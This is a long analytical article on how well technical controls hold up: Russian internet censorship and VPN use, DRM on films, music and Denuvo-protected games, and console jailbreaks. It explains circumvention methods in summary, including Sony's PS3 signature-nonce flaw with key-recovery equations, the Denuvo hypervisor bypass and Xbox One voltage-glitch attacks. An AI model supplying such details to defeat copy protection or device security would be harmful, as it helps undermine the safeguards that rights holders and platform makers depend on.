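WebTunnel, which makes Tor traffic look like ordinary web browsing, worked well in Russia for months after its bridges became available in December 2024. In June 2025 the censors listed most of the bridges. Tor then handed out bridge addresses through Telegram, where the censors found them harder to collect in bulk. This helped until Telegram itself became a target in 2026.

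Russia has gone furthest towards an allowlist on mobile networks. Since May 2025, authorities in 83 regions have shut down mobile internet at least once, usually citing Ukrainian drones, according to the Moscow Times article *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life*. From autumn 2025, phones could still reach sites on an approved list during these shutdowns, and many VPNs stopped working.

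Limiting mobile users to approved sites, once an exception in Russia, has become common. In July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, were unrestricted, according to Meduza's summary of a report in the Russian daily *Kommersant* on data from the network-monitoring company Vigo. In more than 60% of sessions, users could reach only approved sites. Across Russia, connections in this mode had risen by an average of 31% since January.

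That figure covers mobile sessions, so it does not mean that 70% of people lacked open internet access. Many could still get it at home. The average may also overstate the restriction a typical resident faced, because it seems to give small regions the same weight as large ones. In Moscow and its surrounding region, where about half of the district's people live, about 49% of sessions were unrestricted at the end of July, compared with 12% in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod. Weighting by population would probably give an average above 30.5%.

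Russia is also spending more on ordinary filtering. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports a record 60 billion rubles over three years, roughly $740 million at early-2026 exchange rates. The official target is 92% effectiveness in blocking VPNs by 2030. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, calls this a vague goal that lets agencies claim they spent the money properly. The target is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 92% refers to services, traffic or users.

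Capacity is a more immediate problem. Industry sources said in March 2026 that the filters could no longer handle the load, partly because Telegram's built-in proxy generated a lot of meaningless traffic. When the equipment overloads, it sometimes lets everything through, including WhatsApp. The government plans to raise total capacity from 382 terabits per second in 2025 to 954 by 2030.

### How many Russians use VPNs

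Russian censors originally assumed that few people would bother to get around a block, and Kolomychenko thinks they were right until 2022. Then they blocked services that people already used every day. Chinese censorship also works badly in such cases, as the Instagram block of 2014 suggested, but Russia did this on a much larger scale.

The estimates of current use differ partly because they count different things:

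| Source of estimate | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Levada, an independent pollster, March 2026 | 36% | Respondents who say they use a VPN |
| Re: Russia's adjustment of the polls | 45% or more | Adults, allowing for people who hide their use |
| Russian Field, April 2026 | Over 50% | People aged 18 to 45 who admit using one |
| Institute of Social Marketing, 2025 | 46% | Respondents who have ever used one |
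| ZaTelekom's model, April 2026 | Up to 66 million people, over 45% | Users inferred from internet searches |

The model appears in an article by the political scientist Mikhail Komin for CEPA, an American research centre. It does not rely on people telling pollsters the truth, but a search does not always mean a new user. When Roskomnadzor disables a popular VPN, that VPN's existing customers search for a replacement. Downloads can also overstate the number of new users, since many people install several VPNs as backups.

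This may explain why Levada's figure was 36% in both early 2025 and March 2026, even though VPN downloads in March 2026 were, by Komin's account, 14 times higher than a year earlier. Many new users may have hidden their VPN use from pollsters during an official campaign against VPNs, or existing users may have been replacing tools that had stopped working. The long-term rise is clearer, because Levada's figure was only 23% at the start of 2022.

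### Whether blocking worked, and at what price

Komin and Kolomychenko both think the Kremlin will struggle to win, and the first weeks of the Telegram block support them. The state most wanted to cut off readers of independent news, but those readers already knew how to use a VPN. Traffic to independent channels fell by only 12–16%, compared with a drop of up to 40% for channels that support the government.

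Later evidence is better for the censors. Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), a poll on where Russians get their news, found that the share of Russians using Telegram channels had halved after the block, to about one in ten. Komin also accepts that platforms keep fewer users the longer a block lasts. A country can therefore have more VPN users than ever while the services it blocks have a much smaller audience.

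The growth in VPN use is also mostly a response to blocklists. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told The Moscow Times that fully blocking VPNs is basically impossible without nationwide allowlists. He thought Russia would not adopt them, because it needs the global internet to sell oil and buy drone parts. The mobile figures from July suggest that the government will accept allowlists on mobile networks while leaving home and office connections more open.

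Even partial measures cause harm. On 3 April 2026, apps at several of Russia's largest banks failed, and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped taking cards. One security expert blamed "friendly fire" from VPN blocking, although Roskomnadzor reportedly told news outlets to remove stories making that connection. In an August poll on everyday disruptions, Levada Center's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом, блокировка мессенджеров, нехватка бензина* (2026), one in five Russians said that internet restrictions had seriously hampered their lives. These are signs of economic damage, but they don't measure the national total.

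Filterwatch cites reports that the January blackout cost Iran's economy 5 trillion tomans a day, about $31 million at the exchange rate it used in March. That gives a rough estimate of $2.75 billion for an 88-day shutdown, though the real daily loss was probably lower while the domestic network was running.

Filterwatch believes that such losses helped to end the January blackout, and Prakash predicted that month that cost would eventually force the government to restore some access. Five weeks after that prediction, Iran began a shutdown almost nine times as long as January's. Cost evidently limits how long a government keeps its people offline, but a government that fears for its survival may tolerate months of losses. If it mainly wants to stop protesters from organising, a shutdown of a few weeks may be enough.

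On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink's satellite internet became widespread, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut off the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab thinks this was mainly an attempt to scare people out of buying terminals. It argues that a power cut would also stop hospitals, water pumps and the government's own work, while terminals with batteries might stay online.

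## Copy protection on films, music and PC games

Digital rights management, or DRM, means technical limits on copying or using films, music, books and games. A censor runs its filters on equipment that the state controls, but a film studio has to protect its work on a player in the customer's home. That player must hold everything needed to show the film, including the decryption key. Since any customer may be an attacker, the studio can only try to hide the key inside the device. Even if it succeeds, someone can still record the picture and sound, usually at some loss of quality.

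### One leaked copy supplies everyone

Four Microsoft engineers built a general argument on this weakness in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

- Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
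- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users to each other.

If all three hold, DRM can stop nearly everyone from copying a film and still fail. If it stops 999,999 customers in a million, the one remaining customer can supply all the others, who only need to know how to find and download a file. A method that works on a single player is enough to release every film that player can show, so the leak does not require a class break.

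The engineers also listed what sharing needs: a way to add new works, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search. DRM tries to keep new works from being added, but legal action against search had worked better. The file-sharing service Napster kept a central index of its users' songs, and when courts ordered it to remove copyrighted ones, the library shrank and users left. Biddle and colleagues thought that if sharing ever shrank back to isolated groups of friends, even weak DRM could be highly effective, because a leaked copy would not spread far.

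Their advice to publishers treated the pirate copy as a rival product. DRM makes the legal version less useful than the free one, so it may drive customers away. They thought a music seller would probably earn more from unprotected files, and that publishers had to compete on convenience and low cost. The paper makes a technical prediction, that popular works will leak, and a commercial one, that DRM will often be unprofitable.

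### DVDs and Blu-ray

Film DVDs went on sale in 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted the film and gave licensed players keys to decrypt it. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that could decrypt the discs using a key left exposed in one software player. The industry could have left that key off future discs, but other programmers soon showed that the encryption was weak enough to break without it. The studios could not replace CSS because millions of people owned players that could not read discs encrypted any other way, so the protection stayed broken for the life of the format.

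CSS had held for about three years, partly because few people had a reason to attack it. Biddle and colleagues observe that the break came very soon after better compression, larger hard drives and faster connections made sharing films practical.

DeCSS spread across websites and appeared on T-shirts, although US law banned its distribution. Yet in 2002, three years after the break, Biddle and colleagues judged that protected DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". Price and convenience explain much of this success. A film was then a very large download, and a legal rental cost a few dollars, so only determined or very price-sensitive people pirated films.

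CSS also gave the studios legal protection after it was broken. Companies needed a CSS licence to make DVD players, and the licence restricted copying. In 2009 a US court stopped RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program for copying DVDs onto a computer. People could still get around CSS by downloading a free decryption tool, but the studios could use CSS to keep such tools out of ordinary shops.

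The designers of the next system, AACS, expected it to be broken and planned for repairs. Each disc carries a block of data from which any approved player can calculate the key to the film. If attackers extract a player's keys, the licensing body can change the block on later discs so those keys stop working. Legitimate owners of that player may then need an update before they can watch new films.

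AACS reached shops in 2006 on Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD. That December a pseudonymous programmer published a tool for decrypting HD DVDs, and in February 2007 another programmer found a single key that opened every disc then on sale in either format. The licensing body replaced the key that spring, but hackers had the new one by the time the new discs went on sale. Studios then added a second layer of protection, BD+, to some Blu-ray discs, and by March 2008 the company SlySoft was selling software that defeated it.

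Revocation forced the attackers to keep working, but it suits films badly because it protects only discs pressed afterwards. Nobody can recall a decrypted film from the internet. Revocation also fails if the secret used to generate all the keys leaks. In 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a television, so anyone can now generate new device keys as fast as the industry revokes old ones.

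### Music without DRM, and streaming with it

Music companies were in an even weaker position because they sold the same songs on CDs, which normally had no encryption. In an open letter of February 2007, Steve Jobs of Apple pointed out that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the music companies had sold more than 20 billion unprotected ones on CD. DRM inconvenienced people who paid for downloads but did nothing to stop copying from CDs, the main source of pirate copies.

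EMI began selling downloads without DRM that year. The other three major labels followed, and in January 2009 Apple announced that its entire music store would soon drop DRM. The labels dropped DRM at different times, so Laurina Zhang could compare albums that had lost it with albums that still had it. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), she found that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10% overall, by about 30% for less popular albums, and not at all for top sellers. This supports the commercial prediction of 2002 fairly well, at least for a product that pirates could already get elsewhere.

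After the music industry dropped DRM, worldwide revenue from recorded music kept falling until about 2014. It then recovered as people subscribed to streaming services such as Spotify, which offers a huge catalogue for roughly the price of one album a month. Streaming services use DRM, so its removal cannot explain the recovery. The price and convenience of the subscriptions are much more likely causes, along with legal pressure that made the free alternatives less reliable.

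Film streaming services can also succeed commercially even though their films leak. Pirates usually post a copy within hours of a film's release on a streaming service, yet Netflix ended 2024 with more than 300 million paying subscribers. Its DRM probably helps a little by making copying a job for specialists, but it does not keep the films off pirate sites. Some paying customers also get a worse picture, because Netflix sends its highest resolutions only to devices with stronger protection.

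A streaming company can, however, control access to its own service, which a disc maker cannot do after the sale. Netflix estimated in 2022 that over 100 million households were watching on someone else's account. It began restricting this widely in 2023, and its subscriber numbers rose strongly, although a cheaper plan with adverts also helped. Netflix could see which accounts were in use and refuse to serve them, so it did not need to hide anything on the customer's device.

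### Why a game is easier to protect

A game is a program, so it can keep checking which machine it is running on, whereas any device can play a decrypted film. For this reason, Biddle and colleagues thought that tying software to one machine was easier than protecting a film or a song, even though attackers had broken every such system so far. They thought success depended on attackers being unable to fake the machine's identity and finding it hard to edit the checks out of the program.

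Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells the best-known protection of this kind for PC games. The software fingerprints the customer's hardware and issues a licence that works only on that machine. It also disguises parts of the game's code and runs them inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. The Escapist explains that a cracker who wants to share the game has to find the altered parts and write versions that work on any computer. Crackers have to repeat much of that work for the next game. Console makers can build such checks into hardware they design, but a PC game has to run on whatever computer the customer owns.

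Denuvo has long said that its goal is to delay cracks. Its sales director, Thomas Goebl, said the aim was "to help publishers to secure the initial sales windows of their games", according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo-protected games will continue to get cracked faster and faster*. In 2018 Denuvo stressed the first 14 days after release, as TorrentFreak reported, so the protection it sells is meant to last a few weeks.

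### What an early crack costs a publisher

Measuring this is difficult because a popular game attracts both more buyers and more pirates. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, avoided this problem in *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, which covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. heise online's *Games* reports that Volckmann found no trait that explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. Expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner, and TechSpot adds that genre and popularity made no difference either.

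If the timing of a crack is effectively random, games that have just been cracked five weeks after release should, on average, be like uncracked games of the same age in every other way. If the two groups' sales then diverge, the cracks are probably the cause.

Volckmann had no direct sales data and estimated revenue from Steam reviews and player counts. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks cost close to zero. According to TechSpot, Denuvo protected around 15% of average revenue across the whole sample.

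These results fit a game whose weekly sales halve every three weeks, if a crack cuts all later sales by a fifth. Volckmann did not use this formula, but on those assumptions a crack T weeks after release costs this share of total revenue:

loss = 20% × 2^(−T/3)

That gives 20% at release, 5% at week six and 1.25% at week twelve.

A 20% loss hurts publishers, but it also counts against a strong version of the darknet argument. The publisher kept about four fifths of its revenue even though everyone could get a free copy in the first week. Some pirates would never have bought the game, and some buyers presumably paid because they respect the law, fear malware or prefer an easy purchase with automatic updates. The study doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

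Its estimates have other limits. Reviews and player counts may track revenue poorly. All 86 games came from publishers who chose to use Denuvo, so the result may not carry over to a small studio's game. The timing of cracks looked random only among games that crackers wanted to attack. Something Volckmann could not measure, such as excitement before launch, might also have affected both the crackers and sales.

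The comparison also covers only games that had Denuvo, whether cracked or not, so it leaves out any sales that publishers lost because players dislike Denuvo itself. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research there suggesting that players rate Denuvo games worse than others. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* lists possible reasons. Denuvo limits how many machines a customer can activate, requires periodic contact with its servers, and could leave games unplayable if those servers close. Many players also blame it for stuttering and slower performance, which the company denies. Publishers reportedly pay monthly fees or a charge for each activation, which come out of the revenue that Denuvo saves.

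Volckmann concluded that there was "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months. According to TechSpot, Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix already remove it some months after launch. Removing it frees later customers from most of the burden and loses very little revenue. Publishers are unusual among defenders because they can measure the protection window and switch the safeguard off when it ends.

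### Crack times from 2014 to 2025

Before Denuvo, a copy protection system for PC games, games were often cracked on the day they were released. The first Denuvo crack, in 2014, took about a month, according to Tom's Hardware, and later ones took longer. Techdirt's *Remember When Cracking Groups Said Denuvo Would End Game Piracy?* (2016) reports that the cracking group 3DM thought the protection might become essentially uncrackable. In August 2016 another group cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, which used Denuvo.

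The delay then fell sharply. Techdirt's *Multiple Titles Using Denuvo Cracked On Release Day* (2017) describes cracks within four to nine days that summer and on the day of release that autumn. Denuvo improved its protection, and 2018 was better for publishers, but PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* found that several games released in early 2019 had lasted less than a week. The table gives examples from these reports and later coverage. Its last column applies the formula above, so it shows an average effect, not an estimate for each game.

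| Game | Year | Time to crack | Implied loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom* | 2016 | About 4 months | Under 1% |
| *Prey*, *Tekken 7*, *Sonic Mania* | 2017 | 4 to 9 days | 15–18% |
| *FIFA 18* | 2017 | Same day | 20% |
| *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* | 2018 | 36 days | 6% |
| *FIFA 19* | 2018 | 63 days | 2.5% |
| *Resident Evil 2* | 2019 | 6 days | 16% |
| *Ace Combat 7* | 2019 | 13 days | 13% |
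| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 2023 | Over 3 years | Almost nothing |

Reporters chose these games, so the sample does not show the true distribution for each year. Lists of crack times also leave out games that nobody has cracked, which would raise any average crack time. The Escapist found that crackers had broken just over two thirds of 111 Denuvo games, in an undated count probably from around 2020.

Denuvo was most effective from 2020 to 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two people were cracking it, first Empress and then voices38, and that most games stayed uncracked. The rest were usually cracked long after release, when the formula implies almost no loss. The first assumption of 2002 was still true, since somebody could still produce a copy, but the "some users" in it were now one or two people, who could not keep up with new releases.

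### The bypass that worked on every game

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a method that avoided most of the crackers' usual work. The method uses a hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system and controls what information the software above it receives. When the game checks the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the check and returns the answer needed to pass. The bypass therefore left in place the checks that Denuvo had spent years making hard to remove. Denuvo's protection no longer met the other condition that Biddle and colleagues had set, that attackers must be unable to fake the machine's identity.

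MKDev demonstrated the method on one game and explained how it worked, and others soon applied it widely. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) reports that *Resident Evil Requiem* leaked within hours of its release and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. Pirates also bypassed Denuvo on older games that had resisted for months. Flores's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* reports that only 52 were left in spring 2026 and none about a month later. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* makes a slightly narrower claim that excludes VR games. Pirates took about five months to use a general bypass on nearly all of Denuvo's catalogue, after about eleven years without one.

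Using a bypass was much riskier than using a conventional crack. Players had to turn off important Windows security features and install a pirate group's software at the deepest level of their computer, where a flaw could give an intruder almost undetectable control. The bypasses also ran badly on many Intel machines. FitGirl, who compresses and redistributes pirated games, at first refused to carry them but relented after the bypasses' developers removed the worst requirements. TorrentFreak knew of no major security incident by the end of March, but some players kept waiting for full cracks, and a writer at DSOGaming called disabling the security features "a no-no for me".

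The burden of circumvention had therefore moved from the cracker to each user, which makes the damage to sales hard to judge. Flores reports in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2026* that *Resident Evil Requiem* had a bypass on its first day and a full crack after 41 days, the first for any 2026 game. The formula gives a loss of about 5% if everyone waited for the full crack, and 20% if the bypass was as good as a crack. The true figure is probably in between, though Volckmann's data ended three years before anyone had such a bypass.

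Irdeto said in March that it was preparing updated protection that would not slow games down or need deeper access to players' computers. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* later reported that Denuvo and the publisher 2K had added a compulsory online check every 14 days to some games. Someone who takes a handheld PC on a long trip may find that a game they paid for no longer starts. FitGirl had expected such stricter licence checks and thought that pirates might bypass them too. Denuvo could no longer promise publishers a first fortnight without piracy, which was the main thing it had sold them. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* still overstated the case by calling it "completely useless", because some pirates refuse the bypass and wait weeks for a crack.

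Full cracks also began to come out faster at the same time. According to Notebookcheck, voices38 released five in about 24 hours on 5 and 6 September 2026, and a second cracker, 0xZeOn, released a sixth. All six were for games from earlier years, so they probably cost publishers little, but they suggest that the skilled labour needed for conventional cracks was becoming less scarce.

### Suing the people who make the cracks

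When so few people can break a system, removing one of them might protect it better than a new version would. Denuvo had already tried this in 2018, when Bulgarian police acted on its complaint and seized the computers of Voksi, then one of the most prolific crackers. PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi* quotes Voksi as saying, "I won't be able to do what I did anymore". Voksi's group shut down, but by early 2019 others had cracked several major games within days.

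On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a US court over cracks for at least 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) lists some of them, including the 2026 releases *Pragmata* and *007 First Light*. The suit seemed to have more effect on people it did not name. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a group known for the hypervisor bypasses disbanded two weeks later, after a member cited legal action as a concern. The group's breakup may slow new bypasses, but MKDev's explanation of the method is already public.

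The named target, a cracker called voices38, was harder to reach. Biddle and colleagues noted in 2002 that successful legal attacks on file sharing all depended on identifying someone. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that Denuvo demanded account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. Reddit refused, and the other two had nothing that revealed who voices38 was. The cracker had deleted one Steam account on the day the court approved the requests.

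On 26 November Denuvo asked the court to give it until 15 March 2027 to pursue internet providers in several countries and a cryptocurrency exchange. voices38, who had told other pirates in September that "everything will continue as normal", was still releasing cracks.

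## Game consoles, from the first Xbox to the Xbox One

A game console is a computer meant to run only software its maker has approved. Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony, unlike Denuvo, design the machines they protect, so they can build protection into the chips. They often make little or no profit on the console and rely on game sales, so copying hurts them directly. In slides presented at CHES (2002), a conference on secure hardware, the hardware hacker Andrew Huang listed what Microsoft wanted to prevent on the first Xbox, including copying, cheating and people turning a subsidised console into an ordinary PC.

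A console jailbreak is a hack that lets the console run unapproved software. Some people want one to play copied games, and others want to run homebrew (programs that hobbyists write) or the free operating system Linux.

### The chain of trust

Modern consoles rely on a chain of trust, in which each program checks the next one before running it:

1. When the owner turns on the console, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the factory builds permanently into a chip.
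2. The boot ROM reads the next program, the bootloader, from storage and checks its digital signature. Only the maker has the private key that produces valid signatures, but the console can check them with a matching public key.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks each game.

If someone changes a single byte of the operating system, its signature no longer matches and the console refuses to start it. Attackers therefore look for mistakes in programs the maker has already signed, such as a game that mishandles a damaged save file.

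Whether the maker can repair a mistake depends on where it is in the chain. If it is in the operating system, the maker can sign a corrected version and send it out as an update. The old version still has a valid signature, so the maker must also stop owners from going back to it. The Xbox 360 did this by permanently burning out tiny fuses in its processor during some updates.

An update can't fix a flaw in the boot ROM, because the code is part of the silicon and nothing runs before it that could load a corrected copy. An attacker who uses the flaw to take control can skip every later check, including any that an update adds. The maker can correct the chip in future consoles, but those already sold keep the flaw.

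In April 2018, the console hacking group fail0verflow published a flaw in the boot ROM of the first Nintendo Switch's Nvidia processor. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* called the flaw so obvious that several people had found it independently. The group had worried that publishing would mainly help pirates, but decided that someone else would soon release the flaw anyway. Nintendo could not fix the consoles it had already sold and could only correct the flaw in new ones.

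Patches have limits too, because an owner can refuse to install them. But console makers usually require the latest system software for online play and often for new games, so the owner of a jailbroken console may have to give up the jailbreak to play a new release.

### Ten consoles since 2001

A break counts as serious in the table if it let people play copied games or run their own software with much more access than an ordinary game or app has. The times for the first Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the Wii come from *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010), a post by a programmer who had worked on running Linux on the first Xbox.

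| Console and launch | First serious public break | Type of flaw | Could the maker patch it? | Difficulty for an ordinary owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, November 2001 | After about 4 months | Secret start-up code readable between chips | Only in new consoles | Hard at first, because owners had to fit a chip |
| Xbox 360, November 2005 | Within 12 months | Rewritable disc-drive software, then a hypervisor bug | The bug, yes; the drives, only partly | Moderate, because owners had to open the console |
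| Wii, November 2006 | After about 1 month | Weakly protected disc drive, later a faulty signature check | Not fully in about 30 million consoles | Easy once software methods appeared |
| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | August 2010, 45 months | USB bug, then exposed signing keys | The bug, yes; the keys, only partly | Easy with a plug-in device |
| PlayStation 4, November 2013 | December 2015, 25 months | Operating-system bugs | Yes | Easy from about 2018, on old system software |
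| Xbox One, November 2013 | March 2026, over 12 years | Voltage faults during start-up | No, but only the 2013 model is affected | Very hard |
| Switch, March 2017 | April 2018, 13 months | Boot ROM bug | Only in new consoles | Moderate, with a cheap tool and a computer |
| PlayStation 5, November 2020 | October 2022, 23 months | Operating-system bug | Yes | Moderate, on old system software |
| Xbox Series X and S, November 2020 | None known by December 2026 | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
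| Switch 2, June 2025 | October 2026, 16 months | Operating-system bug | Yes, within weeks | Hard, with limited benefits |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as breaking a console. Steil gives one month for the Wii, for example, but in the talk *Console Hacking 2010*, fail0verflow members Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) said that modified disc drives came first and that hackers fully broke the console only after about a year. The PlayStation 4 date is for a public demonstration, and owners waited longer for a practical tool.

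The median time to first break rose from 8 months for the four consoles launched between 2001 and 2006 to about two years for the six launched since 2013, counting the Xbox Series as unbroken so far. Over the same period, the makers added more protection. Slides by Bushing and colleagues compare four consoles on 14 security features, such as encrypted memory and a hypervisor. The first Xbox had 4 and the Xbox 360 had 9.

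Steil also found a "pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a device's security and how long hackers took to break it. One exception was Nintendo's GameCube, which had weak security but lasted a year. Steil thought hackers had neglected it because they were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

Ten consoles from three companies are too few to separate the effect of better security from everything else that changed. The consoles also differ in popularity, how much hobbyists could do without a jailbreak, and how many of their games people could play on a PC. The Xbox Series builds on the design of the Xbox One, so their results are not independent. Without those two consoles, the median since 2013 would be about 20 months, which is still longer than in the earlier group but based on only four machines.

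### How the older consoles fell

Microsoft hid the first Xbox's start-up code inside a chip, but the chip sent the code to the processor unencrypted. The speed of the connection made the code harder to read, but Huang built a circuit board that could capture it. A hacker commenting on Steil's post said that Huang's equipment cost under $200 and that the project had destroyed only one console.

The Wii was much easier to attack. Nintendo released nine system updates in the console's first years, and Bushing and colleagues said that eight mainly patched holes. By September 2010 a million people had installed the group's Homebrew Channel, a free program for launching hobbyist software. That was about 1.4% of the 73 million Wiis sold. Many pirates probably used other tools, so a larger share of owners probably benefited from some kind of break, but the figure suggests that most owners had little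 interest in homebrew even when it was free and fairly easy to install.

On the PlayStation 3, Sony made a mistake with the signatures themselves. Its signing method combines a private key, d, with a secret number, k, which must be different each time. A signature has two parts: r, which comes from k, and s, which also depends on a fingerprint of the program, h. In the special arithmetic that the method uses,

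s = (h + r × d) / k

Sony used the same k repeatedly. Two signatures then had the same r, and anyone could subtract one equation from the other to find first k and then the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r

fail0verflow presented this in December 2010. It was a class break, because anyone with the right keys could sign their own software and the console would accept it. Sony used new keys in later updates but could not replace the ones fixed into consoles it had already sold.

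The Xbox 360's software held up better. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* ranks the console's hypervisor among Microsoft's most secure software and counts only one earlier bug in it. The writer found nothing significant in early searches and broke the hypervisor only after seven years of professional security work, nearly 20 years after the console's launch. But other hackers had already bypassed the software in 2011 by disturbing the processor with an electrical pulse during start-up, and chips that automated this attack became common.

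### What Microsoft changed for the Xbox One

In 2019 Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who had worked on Xbox security since 2011, gave a talk on the Xbox One's defences called *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had ended that trend by lasting almost six years without such a hack. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4. Hackers had released a working jailbreak for it in December 2017, and owners with old system software were soon playing copied games. The Xbox One, however, lasted more than six years after the talk.

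Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of another version of the talk, compares securing the console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory while letting anyone with the right key enter easily. Microsoft designed a custom processor with the chip maker AMD and assumed that an attacker may have altered anything the processor reads from outside itself, whether from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory. This design blocks attacks like Huang's, which depend on the connections between chips.

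Microsoft also made every layer of software replaceable except the boot ROM. According to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of a conference talk, the apps, operating system, hypervisor and system firmware all have separate protection, and their encryption keys change between versions. Breaking one version therefore doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Microsoft kept the boot ROM small, with about 19 KB of code, and added random delays and repeated checks to resist electrical interference.

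These layers proved useful in July 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an attack that used a Windows bug and an app from the Xbox store. It worked on the Xbox One and the Xbox Series and gave full control of the virtual machine that runs apps. But De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* explains that owners could already control this part of the console through Microsoft's official developer mode, and that the attack did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched the bug, removed the app from its store and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

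### The break of March 2026

The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM and presented the result at the RE//verse conference in March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's launch. The method, called Bliss, is a physical attack that briefly lowers the processor's voltage at exact moments to cause errors the attacker can exploit. Attacks of this type also matter for limits built into AI chips.

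Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the attack needs two such mistakes. The first makes the processor skip the code that sets up memory protection. The second disrupts a copying operation and makes the processor run the attacker's data. This happens before the boot ROM checks any signatures, so the attacker controls everything that follows.

The attack needs two faults, each of which succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000. At two seconds per attempt, a machine that keeps restarting the console has an even chance of success after about 6,930 attempts, or just under four hours. Finding the right timing was far harder, because Gaasedelen had to build instruments to infer what the chip was doing from signals such as its power use, and needed up to millions of restarts to tune the attack.

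Microsoft cannot patch the flaw on affected consoles. But Bliss requires several hardware modifications and, according to Pure Xbox (2026), works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or X. *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides (Weston, 2018), had already listed protection against such faults as a feature of the Xbox One X. Nobody has publicly shown that Bliss works on the Xbox Series.

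TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could build a chip to automate the attack, as happened with the Xbox 360. A chip would make the attack much easier to use, but it would come too late to do Microsoft much harm, because the company stopped making the Xbox One at the end of 2020, more than five years before the protection was broken. Archivists are among those who benefit now, since they can study and preserve firmware that the protection had kept out of their reach.

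### Do hobbyists break what they cannot open?

Good engineering may not be the only reason the Xbox One lasted so long. fail0verflow has argued that a console attracts fewer skilled attackers if it lets hobbyists run their own software, citing the PlayStation 3 as its main example. Until 2009 every model had OtherOS, an official feature for running Linux. Sony left it out of the slimmer model released that September. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz broke the hypervisor on the older model, and in April a Sony update removed OtherOS from those consoles, though owners could keep it by refusing the update and giving up online play. A commercial jailbreak appeared in August, and fail0verflow presented its own hack in December.

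Steil concluded that the relevant delay was the year or so after Sony began closing the console, not the four years after launch. In Steil's table of devices hacked by 2010, the original motive is almost always Linux or homebrew, with piracy as a side effect. If that is right, Sony provoked the people it needed to keep uninterested. It also took a feature away from customers who had done nothing wrong, and some of them sued.

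Readers of Steil's post disagreed strongly. One who claimed to have developed such a hack said homebrew was often a cover story for piracy. Others pointed out that the first Xbox 360 hack only helped people play copied discs, and that the PlayStation 3 jailbreak was a commercial product aimed at pirates. The argument also has a technical problem, because Hotz got in through OtherOS. Opening a console to hobbyists may give them less reason to attack it, but it also gives attackers more access.

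The table fits fail0verflow's argument fairly well. The three consoles that lasted longest before their first break, the Xbox One, the Xbox Series and the PlayStation 3, all officially allowed some hobbyist software for much of that time. The other seven lasted between one and 25 months. But Microsoft opened developer mode to ordinary Xbox One owners only in 2016, so the console had already lasted almost three years without it. Microsoft also released many Xbox games on PC, where pirates and cheats could find easier targets, and its consoles had unusually strong protection.

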